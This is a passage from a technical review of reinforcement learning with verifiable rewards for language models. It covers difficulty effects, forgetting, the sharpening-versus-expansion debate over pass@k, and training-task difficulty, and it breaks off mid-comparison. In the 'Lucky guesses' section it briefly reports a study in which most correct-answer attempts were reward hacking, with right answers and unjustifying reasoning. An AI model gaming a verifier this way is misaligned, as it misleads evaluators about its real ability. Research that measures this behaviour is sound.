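To find out what had improved, Qin, Park and colleagues used another language model to check whether each solution had a valid plan, meaning all the essential steps, and then whether it made errors in carrying out the plan. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Training mainly reduced errors in execution, mostly basic ones in arithmetic and logic rather than in high-school mathematics. Training also made solve rates much less sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. High temperatures lowered the success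 rate on easy problems before training but made little difference afterwards.

These results are consistent with the model making fewer slips on problems where it can find the method. Most MATH500 problems have one standard method with three or four steps, so there may be little planning left to learn. The result may therefore not carry over to problems where finding the method is the main difficulty.

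Noukhovitch found the biggest gains on "easy" questions, while Qin, Park and colleagues found them on "medium" ones, but the findings are more similar than these labels imply. Noukhovitch's easy AIME questions had an average solve rate of 22.7%, which would count as fairly hard on MATH500. Neither model had much room to improve on problems it already solved nearly every time, and neither made much progress on problems it initially never solved. Evaluators who report results by difficulty band should include the bands' solve rates, because what counts as easy or medium depends on the benchmark and the starting model.

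Noukhovitch also examined reinforcement learning on programming and agent tasks. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often a 35-billion-parameter model solved its software engineering training tasks, with eight attempts per task. Under a common version of GRPO, the average solve rate rose because the rates on some tasks went from middling to high.

### Why partly solved tasks improve fastest

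Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Decugis and colleagues write the gradient of a task's solve rate p, the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest, as:

Gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (S − F)

S is the average direction that makes the model's successful attempts more likely, and F is the corresponding direction for its failed attempts. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. Algorithms can change how much weight each task gets by rescaling the advantages. GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, while MaxRL divides them by the group's mean reward, which favours hard tasks more strongly.

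For groups of eight attempts, the average total weight on the successful attempts, divided by eight, works out as follows:

| Solve rate | No division | GRPO | MaxRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.13 |

All three give less weight to the hardest tasks, because a task with p = 0.02 produces a success in only 15% of groups.

The resulting change in solve rate varies even more between tasks, because a small step along the gradient raises p in proportion to the square of the gradient's length. Without any division, a step on a task at p = 0.5 raises its solve rate about 160 times as much as a step on a task at p = 0.02 raises that task's, if S − F is about equally long for both.

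The training algorithm affects which difficulty band gains most. In the software-engineering runs, MaxRL and a method that rewards success within two attempts shifted progress toward harder tasks. Decugis and colleagues found that concentrating training on tasks with solve rates between 0.25 and 0.4 gave the best pass@100. Their method, FADE, adjusts the emphasis during training and outperformed the fixed alternatives on a programming benchmark at every number of attempts they report.

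This calculation treats each task separately, but all tasks share the same parameters. Qu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which the model sharpens on easy problems and stops learning on hard ones. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, propose a mechanism for the harm to other problems. When the model trains on one attempt, the change in the log-probability of a solution to another problem is approximately:

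Learning rate × advantage of the attempt × dot product of the two gradients

The dot product measures how closely the two gradients align, scaled by their magnitudes. When it is negative, reinforcing a success on one problem makes the other solution less likely, and penalising a failure can do the same when it is positive. The researchers call these harmful cases negative interference.

To measure interference, they collected the base model's own solutions to training problems and tracked the probability of the correct ones, which fell during training. This doesn't prove the model got worse at those problems, because it could have switched to other correct solutions. But across pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference was correlated with a larger fall in pass@128. Interference and the fall in pass@128 could both grow with the length of training, so the correlation is weaker evidence than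 an experiment that removed only the interference.

Nguyen, La and colleagues also found that training mostly helped on problems whose correct solutions were already likely under the base model, and tended to hurt on those whose correct solutions were unlikely, a pattern they call winner-take-all. In their clearest example, the Qwen2.5-Math models start out writing some solutions as code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language is initially more accurate on the training problems, so training shifts the models toward it. On Minerva, another mathematics benchmark, code is initially more accurate, and the models get worse at problems they used to solve with code.

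The average score can rise even when the model stops solving some tasks. Across three models and four benchmarks, GRPO raised pass@1 in all 12 comparisons but lowered pass@k with a large number of attempts in 10 of them. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

A third explanation concerns what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that a model relies too heavily on its earliest learning, so it improves at what it already does well and neglects problems that need different internal representations. They tested this in a controlled experiment with a small image classifier. They first trained it on handwritten digits, with some digits much rarer than others, and then applied GRPO. The more uneven the digit frequencies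 were in the first stage, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits in the second.

For language models the evidence is less direct. The researchers approximated each trained model by extrapolating in a straight line from its starting model. The approximation was close for four models trained by reinforcement learning and very poor for two trained by imitating example solutions. They conclude that reinforcement learning leaves the internal representations almost unchanged. But a straight line approximates any small change well, so the test mainly confirms that the models trained by reinforcement learning changed little. It doesn't establish that this is why they improve slowly on hard problems. Noukhovitch accepts the connection only loosely, calling the Matthew effect "sort of" a primacy bias.

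### How losses hide gains

The change in a band's mean combines gains on some tasks with losses on others, so it helps to report the two separately. This matters most for pass@k, where forgetting on easier problems can hide progress on the hardest. Suppose a model solves 450 of 500 problems within 128 attempts. After training, it solves 10 of the other 50 but no longer solves 15 of the original 450, so its pass@128 falls from 90% to 89%.

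The primacy bias experiments produced a result of this kind. The researchers took a 3-billion-parameter model and MATH problems, removed problems that remained unsolved after training, and divided the others by difficulty. They then trained separate copies of the model on the different parts. Solve rates rose substantially only on the easier parts. The harder parts showed little or no improvement, even when a copy trained on nothing else. After 512 steps, pass@128 on three benchmarks was:

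| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |

Training on hard problems avoided most of the losses, but its gains over the base model are small. On MATH500, the difference is one problem.

When the researchers extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell below its earlier level, mainly because of problems that the base model could already solve. On the problems that the base model had never solved, pass@128 rose steadily. Luck would produce some rise, because a group that starts at zero can't fall. But the model trained on the full dataset didn't show the same improvement, and luck should have raised both models' scores about equally.

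In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) study losses among tasks that the model had seemed to master. They call a task mastered if every attempt in its group succeeds, and they measure retention as the share of mastered tasks that are still mastered at a later step. They call the combined flow of tasks into and out of the mastered set "correct-set turnover". A mastered task gives no reward signal, so nothing directly protects it while updates from other tasks change the model. If the model starts to fail the task occasionally, its groups will include both successes and failures, and it can contribute to training again.

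In one run, 269 of 1,275 reviews of previously mastered tasks, or 21%, included at least one failure. This figure is hard to interpret without a fresh baseline. With groups of eight attempts, a task with a constant solve rate of 0.97 would count as mastered 78% of the time, and 22% of its later reviews would include at least one failure. The training program also requeued tasks that failed a review, so less stable tasks could appear in the records more often.

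A controlled comparison gives better evidence of forgetting. Starting from the same checkpoint, Qin, Yang and colleagues reviewed the same mastered tasks either immediately or after 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Retention was lower when review was delayed, and the gap grew with longer delays. Lucky initial successes would affect both groups equally, so they can't explain the difference.

ReMind is a training method that keeps a queue of mastered tasks. Every fifth step, up to a tenth of the batch comes from the queue. Tasks that the model still solves every time leave the queue, and the others go back to the end. These review tasks make up about 2% of training tasks, and the total number of attempts stays the same. On eight benchmarks that combine images and text, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.9% before training, 60.3% after GRPO and 64.1% after GRPO with ReMind. Raising the share of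 review tasks to 4% or 10% gave no further benefit.

### Attempts to improve the hard band

Noukhovitch proposes a method called Never Give Up to remedy the Matthew effect. It aims to make reinforcement learning work on hard problems in mathematics and code.

Nguyen, La and colleagues train only on problems that the model gets wrong under greedy decoding, and add a penalty for forgetting solutions that the base model could produce. This gave higher pass@k at large k than GRPO in all 12 comparisons, and higher than the base model in nine, but pass@1 was usually slightly lower than with GRPO. These scores don't separate the effect of the problem selection from that of the penalty.

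*Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training with hints. If every attempt at a problem fails, the training program adds a hint and has the model try again, which can produce a useful training signal where there was none. Hints the model wrote itself worked, and hints from a stronger teacher worked better. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) tests a model on 98 mathematics problems on which its measured accuracy was zero. After the researchers supplied simpler subproblems that called for a skill from the original solution, the model solved 78 of the 98 at least once, and its mean accuracy rose to 46.9%.

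The final evaluation has to leave out the help, because succeeding with help doesn't show improvement on the original task. Chen and colleagues found that performance on some hard problems barely improves even when training includes correct attempts.

### Larger models and longer runs

Most of these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Nguyen, La and colleagues report that larger models tend to lose more coverage (the share of problems a model can solve within many attempts), but their figures only partly support this. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost more coverage than the 1.5-billion-parameter one on three benchmarks, but it gained coverage on the 2024 AIME, and its average loss was slightly smaller.

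Far larger models can still gain from reinforcement learning. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model built from Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning. Further training raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 88.3% to 92.8%, and on the harder Terminal-Bench 4 from 21.5% to 27.3%. Because these scores are averages, the 5.8-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4 could come from the model more reliably solving tasks it had sometimes solved before, or from it solving tasks it had never solved.

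*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (2026) divides 156 hardware design problems into four bands by their solve rates before training. The lowest band, from 0 to just under 0.2, improved most, and the easiest band hardly changed. This seems to contradict the Matthew effect, but the lowest band combines problems the model never solved with problems it solved almost one time in five. It would also include most of Noukhovitch's medium AIME questions, which had an average solve rate of 3.8%. Ten of the hardware problems remained at zero in every evaluation. A separate band for problems with no successes would show how much of the gain came from the others.

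Longer training doesn't reliably raise accuracy. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) trained a model to find small details in large images, using 2,042 examples that another model had failed 16 times each. The trained model's accuracy on hard test problems rose from 42.5% to 53.8% by step 10, but was 50.0% at step 200. The researchers attribute the plateau to the many hard problems that earned no reward.

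Some hard problems improve suddenly after a long period without progress. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that this improvement can take hundreds or even thousands of training steps per problem, and that it is less likely with a large mixed training set because each hard problem comes up too rarely. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, each problem came up about seven times, so a hard band that stays flat over a run of that length might still improve with much more practice on the same problems.

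## Whether a newly solved task shows a new ability

When a model starts to solve a task that it used to fail, the natural conclusion is that training has taught it something new. The argument has three steps:

1. The base model fails the task.
2. The trained model solves it.
3. Training has therefore created an ability that the base model lacked.

A base model that fails a task in a given number of attempts might have solved it with more. In that case, training only made an existing solution more likely, which researchers call sharpening. They call it expansion when the trained model solves tasks that the base model could not have solved even with more attempts. A correct answer does not prove ability either, because a model can reach one by luck.

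*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines the distinction formally. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts, and training expands the boundary if it adds at least one problem to that set. If the model could already solve a problem and training only makes it succeed more often, that is an efficiency improvement. This definition is hard to apply because solve rates are rarely exactly zero. With unlimited attempts, nearly every model would solve nearly every problem. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* therefore measures the share of problems each model can solve with a large but finite number of attempts.

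### The large-k test

To test whether a newly solved task shows a new ability, researchers run the model from before and after reinforcement learning hundreds or thousands of times on the same tasks and plot pass@k against k. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) calls the result sharpening if training raises pass@1 but barely changes or even lowers pass@k at large k, and expansion if pass@k rises at large k too.

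The two curves often cross. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. The base model solves each of 90 tasks in 5% of attempts and never solves the other 10. The trained model solves each of 70 tasks in 60% of attempts and never solves the other 30.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 42% |
| 10 | 36% | 70% |
| 30 | 71% | 70% |
| 128 | 90% | 70% |

The trained model solves far more tasks when each model gets only a few attempts, but the base model overtakes it at about the thirtieth. The base model can therefore solve more of the tasks if it gets enough attempts. The trained model may still have learned to solve new ones, since the 70 tasks it solves could include all ten that the base model never solves. Checking this requires a list of the tasks each model solved.

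### The case for sharpening

Much of the sharpening view's prominence comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS. The paper compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on six mathematics benchmarks and several in programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

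They also followed one run of a 7-billion-parameter model on problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics:

| Checkpoint | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Step 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| Step 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
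| Step 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, the model gained 3.2 points of pass@1 on the held-out problems and lost 4.4 points of pass@256.

Task lists from other runs fit the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On part of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

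Yue and colleagues went further and argued that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They found that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, meaning that the base model generally assigned high probability to each successive word. This is weaker evidence than the curves, because the test covered two problems and perplexity is an average over all the words. If a solution of 1,000 words contains one decisive idea that the base model would produce once in a thousand tries, that idea raises the perplexity by less than 1%.

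Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. But a distilled model, which is trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, stayed well above its base model at every k. The paper concludes that the base model sets the boundary of what current RLVR can reach. In a later talk, Yue and colleagues made the weaker claim that gains "rarely expand" that boundary. They also reported the same pattern in Magistral Medium, a much stronger model trained purely by RLVR.

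A benchmark can reveal few new abilities if base models can already solve most of it within the attempts allowed. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) found in *MATH-Beyond* (ICLR 2026) that many open base models solve nearly all of MATH500 and the 2024 AIME within 1,024 attempts. They built a harder test from 53,682 high-school-level competition problems. They kept questions with whole-number answers, removed those that a 7-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts, and took a random sample of the rest. Two stronger models then checked the reference answers, since a wrong answer there would make a problem look impossible.

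The researchers gave each model in their suite 1,024 attempts at the remaining 184 problems. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed to solve, and 41 that no base model solved. The problems aren't especially difficult for people, judging by an AI rating that put their median difficulty at 4 out of 10. The researchers also had to correct for verifiers that mark right answers wrong, for instance because they read only the first of several boxed answers.

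For each trained model, they counted how many of the problems its own base model had failed it could solve within 1,024 attempts:

| Trained model | Method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (8%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (10%) |
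| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (59%) |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66%) |

Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every success in the last column as expansion, which is too generous. If a base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it could fail all 1,024 attempts and still have a 64% chance of solving the problem in a second batch of the same size, without further training. Some of the six to eleven problems that the smaller models gained could therefore be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the distilled models' much larger gains. Those gains show that models of this size can learn to solve such problems, although the training setups differ too much to compare the two methods directly.

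### The case for expansion

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues made the best-known case for expansion, arguing that prolonged reinforcement learning makes some problems solvable that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *What Broke & Why* summarises the recipe as more training steps, a broad range of tasks, and periodic resets of the reference model (the earlier version that the KL penalty keeps the model close to). It found only sharpening with a standard recipe, and it leaves open whether a prolonged one would do better.

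The two Nemotron models in the table are ProRL's released models. Longer training raised their number of newly solved problems from nine to eleven, a small increase that could be due to chance. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, which included a ProRL model, more questions lost a verified success than gained one. These results are compatible with ProRL's claim that some problems become solvable, but they suggest that such problems are few and losses elsewhere outnumber them.

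An artificial task gives a clearer example. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters, so they knew everything it had seen. The model then had to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and earned a reward only if that letter was right. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how far the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded the token limit. At the easiest level, the solution just fit within the limit.

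With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level, 3 at the second, 1 at the third, and none at the two hardest. It failed all of its more than 32,000 attempts on the 32 problems at those two levels, so its average solve rate on them was below 0.01% at 95% confidence. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

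Because the rules were known, the researchers could check how the trained model did so, and they found that it had learned to merge steps. For example, if the rules turned "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it could rewrite "bae" directly as "a", a shortcut that never appeared in its original training data. These sequential shortcuts became more common than single steps only after about 12,500 training iterations, so a shorter run would have ended before most of the change occurred.

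A second model, which trained only on its own successful attempts, improved faster at first and then levelled off. It also tried many shortcuts, but most broke the rules. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed attempts. The simpler method reinforces a bad step that appears in a successful attempt, whereas GRPO discourages the step if it is more common in failed ones. Shortcuts emerged reliably only if the model's earlier training included long chains of consecutive reductions. A control model whose training included reductions about as often, but in shorter chains, did much worse.

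The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logical circuits. After they taught it to remove one gate at a time, it rarely solved circuits that required shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four increasing levels of difficulty, within 16 attempts per circuit and with every step valid. It applied one new kind of shortcut in 7 of 9 possible cases and another, with a different structure, in none of 11. Training had never required either kind.

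This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can assemble known steps into procedures that the starting model practically never produces. But the problems were hard because of the length limit. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose ordinary solution fit within the limit, so with a higher limit it might have solved many of the others in its usual way. The experiment shows that the model learned a new method, but not that the method lets it solve wholly new kinds of problem.

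Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AUXSPEC*, report expansion on a more practical task. Their models read a programming problem and write a formal specification, an exact statement of what a correct program must do, in the proof language Lean. The researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems:

| | Solved before training | Not solved before training |
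|---|---|---|
| Solved after training | 256 | 33 |
| Not solved after training | 1 | 10 |

If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 33 to 1 would occur about once in 250 million times, so sampling luck is not a plausible explanation. The curves don't cross either. The trained model solves 88.2% of the problems within 8 attempts, more than the 85.7% its predecessor solves within 256.

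The predecessor was still improving, though, and its last three doublings of k added 5.8, 4.3 and 2.7 points. If each further doubling added about two thirds as much as the one before, its score would level off near 91%, compared with 96.3% for the trained model at 256 attempts. That extrapolation is rough, but the predecessor would probably solve some of the 33 problems with more attempts.

Two features of the experiment limit the comparison with Yue's. The predecessor had already learned from about 19,500 example solutions, so it wasn't a raw base model. The reward also gave partial credit for output that compiled or passed some of the checks. About 37% of the groups for specification writing contained no full success, but 88% of those still produced a training signal. None would have under a simple pass-or-fail reward, so partial credit could let training make progress on problems where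 ordinary RLVR gets no signal.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the starting model. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning straight from a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly made it more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The paper suggests that the worked solutions had already taught the model what it would otherwise have learned through reinforcement learning. *AUXSPEC* is a counterexample to treating this as a general rule, although its reinforcement learning used different problems from the earlier stage.

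Whether a comparison shows new abilities also depends on when in training it starts. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that, in a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. A comparison that starts after the early phase would show only sharpening.

Whether a task counts as newly solvable can depend entirely on k, the number of attempts allowed per task. *KARL* (2026), on agents that search for information, reports that the trained model's best result from two attempts beats the base model's best from sixteen, and takes this as evidence of learning beyond what the base model knew. But suppose a base model solves every task 5% of the time and training raises this to 50%. The trained model then solves 75% of the tasks in two attempts and the base model solves 56% in sixteen, even though the base model could already solve every task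 given enough attempts.

Researchers also draw opposite conclusions from the same kind of result. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The rise in pass@256 is expansion by the definition in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. Bangera and Gupta read it as sharpening because the model could already solve nearly all the problems before training, and because their probes of its internal activity found no clearer representation of reasoning mistakes after training.

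### Lucky guesses

Large values of k make guessing a serious problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 98% chance in 4,096. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method solved three questions from the 2025 AIME that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained one solved in 4,096 attempts each. With so many attempts, a correct final answer is weak evidence of a correct solution. The paper also reports that the successful answers had high perplexity under both other models, which suggests they were at least unusual for those models.

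Guessing can favour either side of the debate. A base model gives more varied answers than a trained one, so it has more chances to guess the right number, which could explain part of its lead at large k. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful attempts on the hardest problems, those with solve rates below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, excluding an unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. When they removed 12 AIME questions that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, the curves still followed the same pattern. Programming results also support them, since a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

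*Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports expansion on recent AIME exams, but a check of 239 attempts with correct answers classed 96.7% as reward hacking, where the answer is right but the reasoning doesn't justify it. This happened in the base model and all the trained versions. The figure counts attempts, whereas Yue and colleagues asked whether a problem had at least one valid attempt, so both findings can be true. Still, a claim of expansion based only on final answers needs a check of the reasoning behind the newly solved problems.

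The verifier in *AUXSPEC* is harder to satisfy by luck, but it includes judgments by language models. Experts reviewed 100 accepted specifications and confirmed 90. If about a tenth of accepted outputs are wrong, a few of the 33 gains may be wrong too.

### Loss of diversity

Critics of the sharpening view reply that a falling pass@k may reflect a loss of variety and be weak evidence of what the model has learned. RLVR reinforces the successful attempts it samples, so common solutions crowd out rare ones. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models give fewer distinct final answers even as their word choices become less predictable. Yue and colleagues sampled the trained model at a higher temperature, which should restore pass@k if reduced randomness were the whole explanation. This helped slightly but didn't close the gap with the base model.

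In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why ordinary training does so little to improve pass@k when k is large. If a model solves a task in one attempt out of eight, its pass@256 on that task is already almost 1. More training on it can't raise that figure and only narrows the range of solutions. When they trained a model on MATH, its average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth epochs, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

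They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These problems had no successful attempts to reinforce, so the benefit presumably came from making failed approaches less likely. The result supports their main point, that a fall in overall pass@256 can hide real gains. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about forgetting on easy problems.

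### A task with twenty steps

All these tests use a limited number of attempts, and a simple example shows why no such limit can settle the question. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must go right, and the base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, its solve rate is:

0.5^20 = 1/1,048,576, or about one in a million

In 1,024 attempts, the base model has about a 0.1% chance of even one success, and it would need roughly three million attempts for a 95% chance. Suppose training raises the success rate of each of the 20 steps from 50% to 95%. The solve rate becomes 0.95^20, or about 36%, and the model usually succeeds within two or three attempts. By the large-k test, this clearly counts as expansion, even though the base model could already do every step and training less than doubled its reliability at each one.

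A different base model could have the same solve rate because it gets 19 steps right every time but finds the remaining one, an unusual idea, only once in a million attempts. Training that model to 36% would mean teaching it the idea, which most people would call a new ability. Both base models have the same pass@k at every k, so an evaluator can't tell them apart by how often they solve the whole task. The evaluator would have to test the steps separately, for instance by giving the model a correct partial solution and measuring how often it gets the next step right.

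If the base model fails all 1,024 attempts at a task, its solve rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the trained model then succeeds 36% of the time, training has made success at least a hundred times more likely.

### The value of a reliable solution

For someone who wants the task done, the size of that change usually matters more than whether it counts as a new ability. With a solve rate of one in a thousand, a user needs a thousand attempts on average and some way to recognise the one that worked. If the answer to a mathematics problem is unknown, the user may have no way to do this, and taking the most common answer won't help because the correct one is rare. An agent that sends emails or changes a database can't make a thousand attempts. Raising the solve rate to 90% makes such tasks practical for the first time, even if it counts as pure sharpening. Yue and colleagues say the same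 of their own results, calling RLVR "highly useful in practice" because it makes sampling more efficient.

A loss at large k matters more when answers are easy to check, as with programs that have good tests or proofs that a computer can verify, because a user can run the model hundreds of times and keep whatever passes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes a method to protect the tasks that the base model rarely solves, and most of the method's advantage came from not losing those tasks. The evidence covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

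## How hard the training tasks are compared with the benchmark

If a model improves on a benchmark after training on much easier tasks, it has probably learned something that extends beyond those tasks. If the training tasks were just as hard as the benchmark and of the same kind, the model could have improved without learning anything so general. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator has to measure the difficulty of both sets in the same way, for example by comparing one model's solve rates on both under the same conditions. Labels such as "easy" and "hard" aren't comparable between sets, because the makers of each set assign them by their own standards.

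### A fixed scale and a moving scale

The evaluator can use a reference model that takes no part in the training. This model makes several attempts at each task, or at each task in a random sample, and the evaluator compares the averages:

Difficulty gap = reference model's mean solve rate on training tasks − its mean solve rate on benchmark tasks

If the gap is positive, the training tasks are easier for that model. The reference model never changes, so other researchers can put new sets of tasks on the same scale. But the scale depends on what the reference model is good at. A model trained extensively on mathematics will make a mathematics set look easier than a set of programming tasks that people find equally hard. A very strong reference model also hides differences among easy tasks, because it solves nearly all of them.

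Alternatively, the evaluator can measure difficulty by the solve rates of the model being trained. These rates determine which tasks give a training signal, so they better reflect what the model can learn from. But they change as the model improves, usually faster on the training tasks than on the benchmark.

Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, report figures that show this movement. They generated 3,255 tasks that a model completes by typing commands in a terminal, such as analysing log files or converting data. They trained three small models and tested them on held-out tasks of the same kind and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 human-curated terminal tasks.

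| Model | Held-out tasks, before and after | Terminal-Bench 2.0, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% | 4.0 → 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% | 8.5 → 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, after practice on example solutions | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% | 41.5 → 52.3 |

For all three models, the training tasks were easier than the benchmark, and the gap widened. Progress on the training tasks was also a poor predictor of benchmark progress. Qwen2.5-7B gained 43 points on the held-out tasks and about one task on Terminal-Bench, while Qwen3-8B gained 16 points and about five tasks.

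Few training runs measure every task's solve rate at regular intervals, but the training program records a rough summary of these rates. It records the share of groups in which every attempt fails and the share in which every attempt succeeds, which are the groups that give no signal.

Suppose a training set has 100 tasks and the model attempts each one 32 times. At the start, it never solves 30 of the tasks, solves 40 in 30% of attempts, and solves the other 30 in 80% of attempts. After training, it still never solves 20 tasks, but it now solves 10 in 10% of attempts, 40 in 90% of attempts, and the last 30 in every attempt.

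| | Mean solve rate | All failed | All solved | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 36% | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| End | 67% | 20% | 31% | 48% |

A fall in the share of tasks where every attempt fails suggests that the model has begun to solve tasks it couldn't solve before. A rise in the share where every attempt succeeds shows that more tasks have become too easy for the model to learn from. The mean alone can't show either change.

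Both shares depend on the group size, so they can be compared only between runs that use the same size. If the program drops tasks that the model has mastered, the shares describe only the tasks that remain. A task whose verifier rejects every correct answer stays in the all-failed share no matter how much the model improves.

### The Tmax experiments

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared the difficulty of several sets of terminal tasks, then trained the same model on each. The paper appeared in June 2026, and a November revision changed some of the tasks and scores. Their own set began with about 14,600 tasks, which a language model wrote from random combinations of properties such as field of work, programming language and number of commands required.

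The Tmax paper measured difficulty by having Google's Gemini-3-Flash-Preview attempt 250 tasks from each set eight times each. The model succeeded in 92% of its attempts on Endless Terminals and 41% on CLI-Gym. With this many tasks, the standard error is at most about three points, so sampling luck can't explain the difference. In the June version, Tmax's own tasks were about as hard as CLI-Gym's and had the lowest pass@8 of all the sets.

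Endless Terminals is easy partly because Gandhi and colleagues kept a task only if o3, an OpenAI model, solved it at least once in 16 attempts. This filter removed about half of the candidates, and o3 solved roughly half of the remaining tasks in all 16 attempts.

Ivison and colleagues don't report a Terminal-Bench score for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, so their measurements rank the training sets by difficulty but don't show how far each set is from the benchmark in difficulty. A score from another evaluation would be only a rough substitute, because results depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to the terminal. On Terminal-Bench Lite, a separate set of 100 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 61.4% with one harness and 56.1% with another.

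The training comparison used Qwen 3.5 9B. Each step needed eight groups of 32 attempts at one task, each group containing both successes and failures, and the program kept drawing tasks until it had enough such groups. With Tmax's tasks, it discarded an average of five to seven all-failed groups per step, or about 40% of the groups it drew. The model could therefore solve roughly 60% of the tasks at least once in 32 attempts.

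Easy data wasted far more computation. By the end of training on Endless Terminals, the program was generating about 1,800 attempts per step, seven times the minimum of 256. With SWE-Smith, a large set of bug-fixing tasks, it had to go through 200 to 300 tasks to find eight with mixed results. The researchers stopped that run at about 100 steps instead of the usual 500.

A simple rule that harder training tasks give better results doesn't fit the benchmark scores. In the revised version, training on Endless Terminals raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 20.5% to 28.4%, while the much harder CLI-Gym raised it only to 24.6%. The June version gives a fuller comparison, with standard errors from three evaluation runs:

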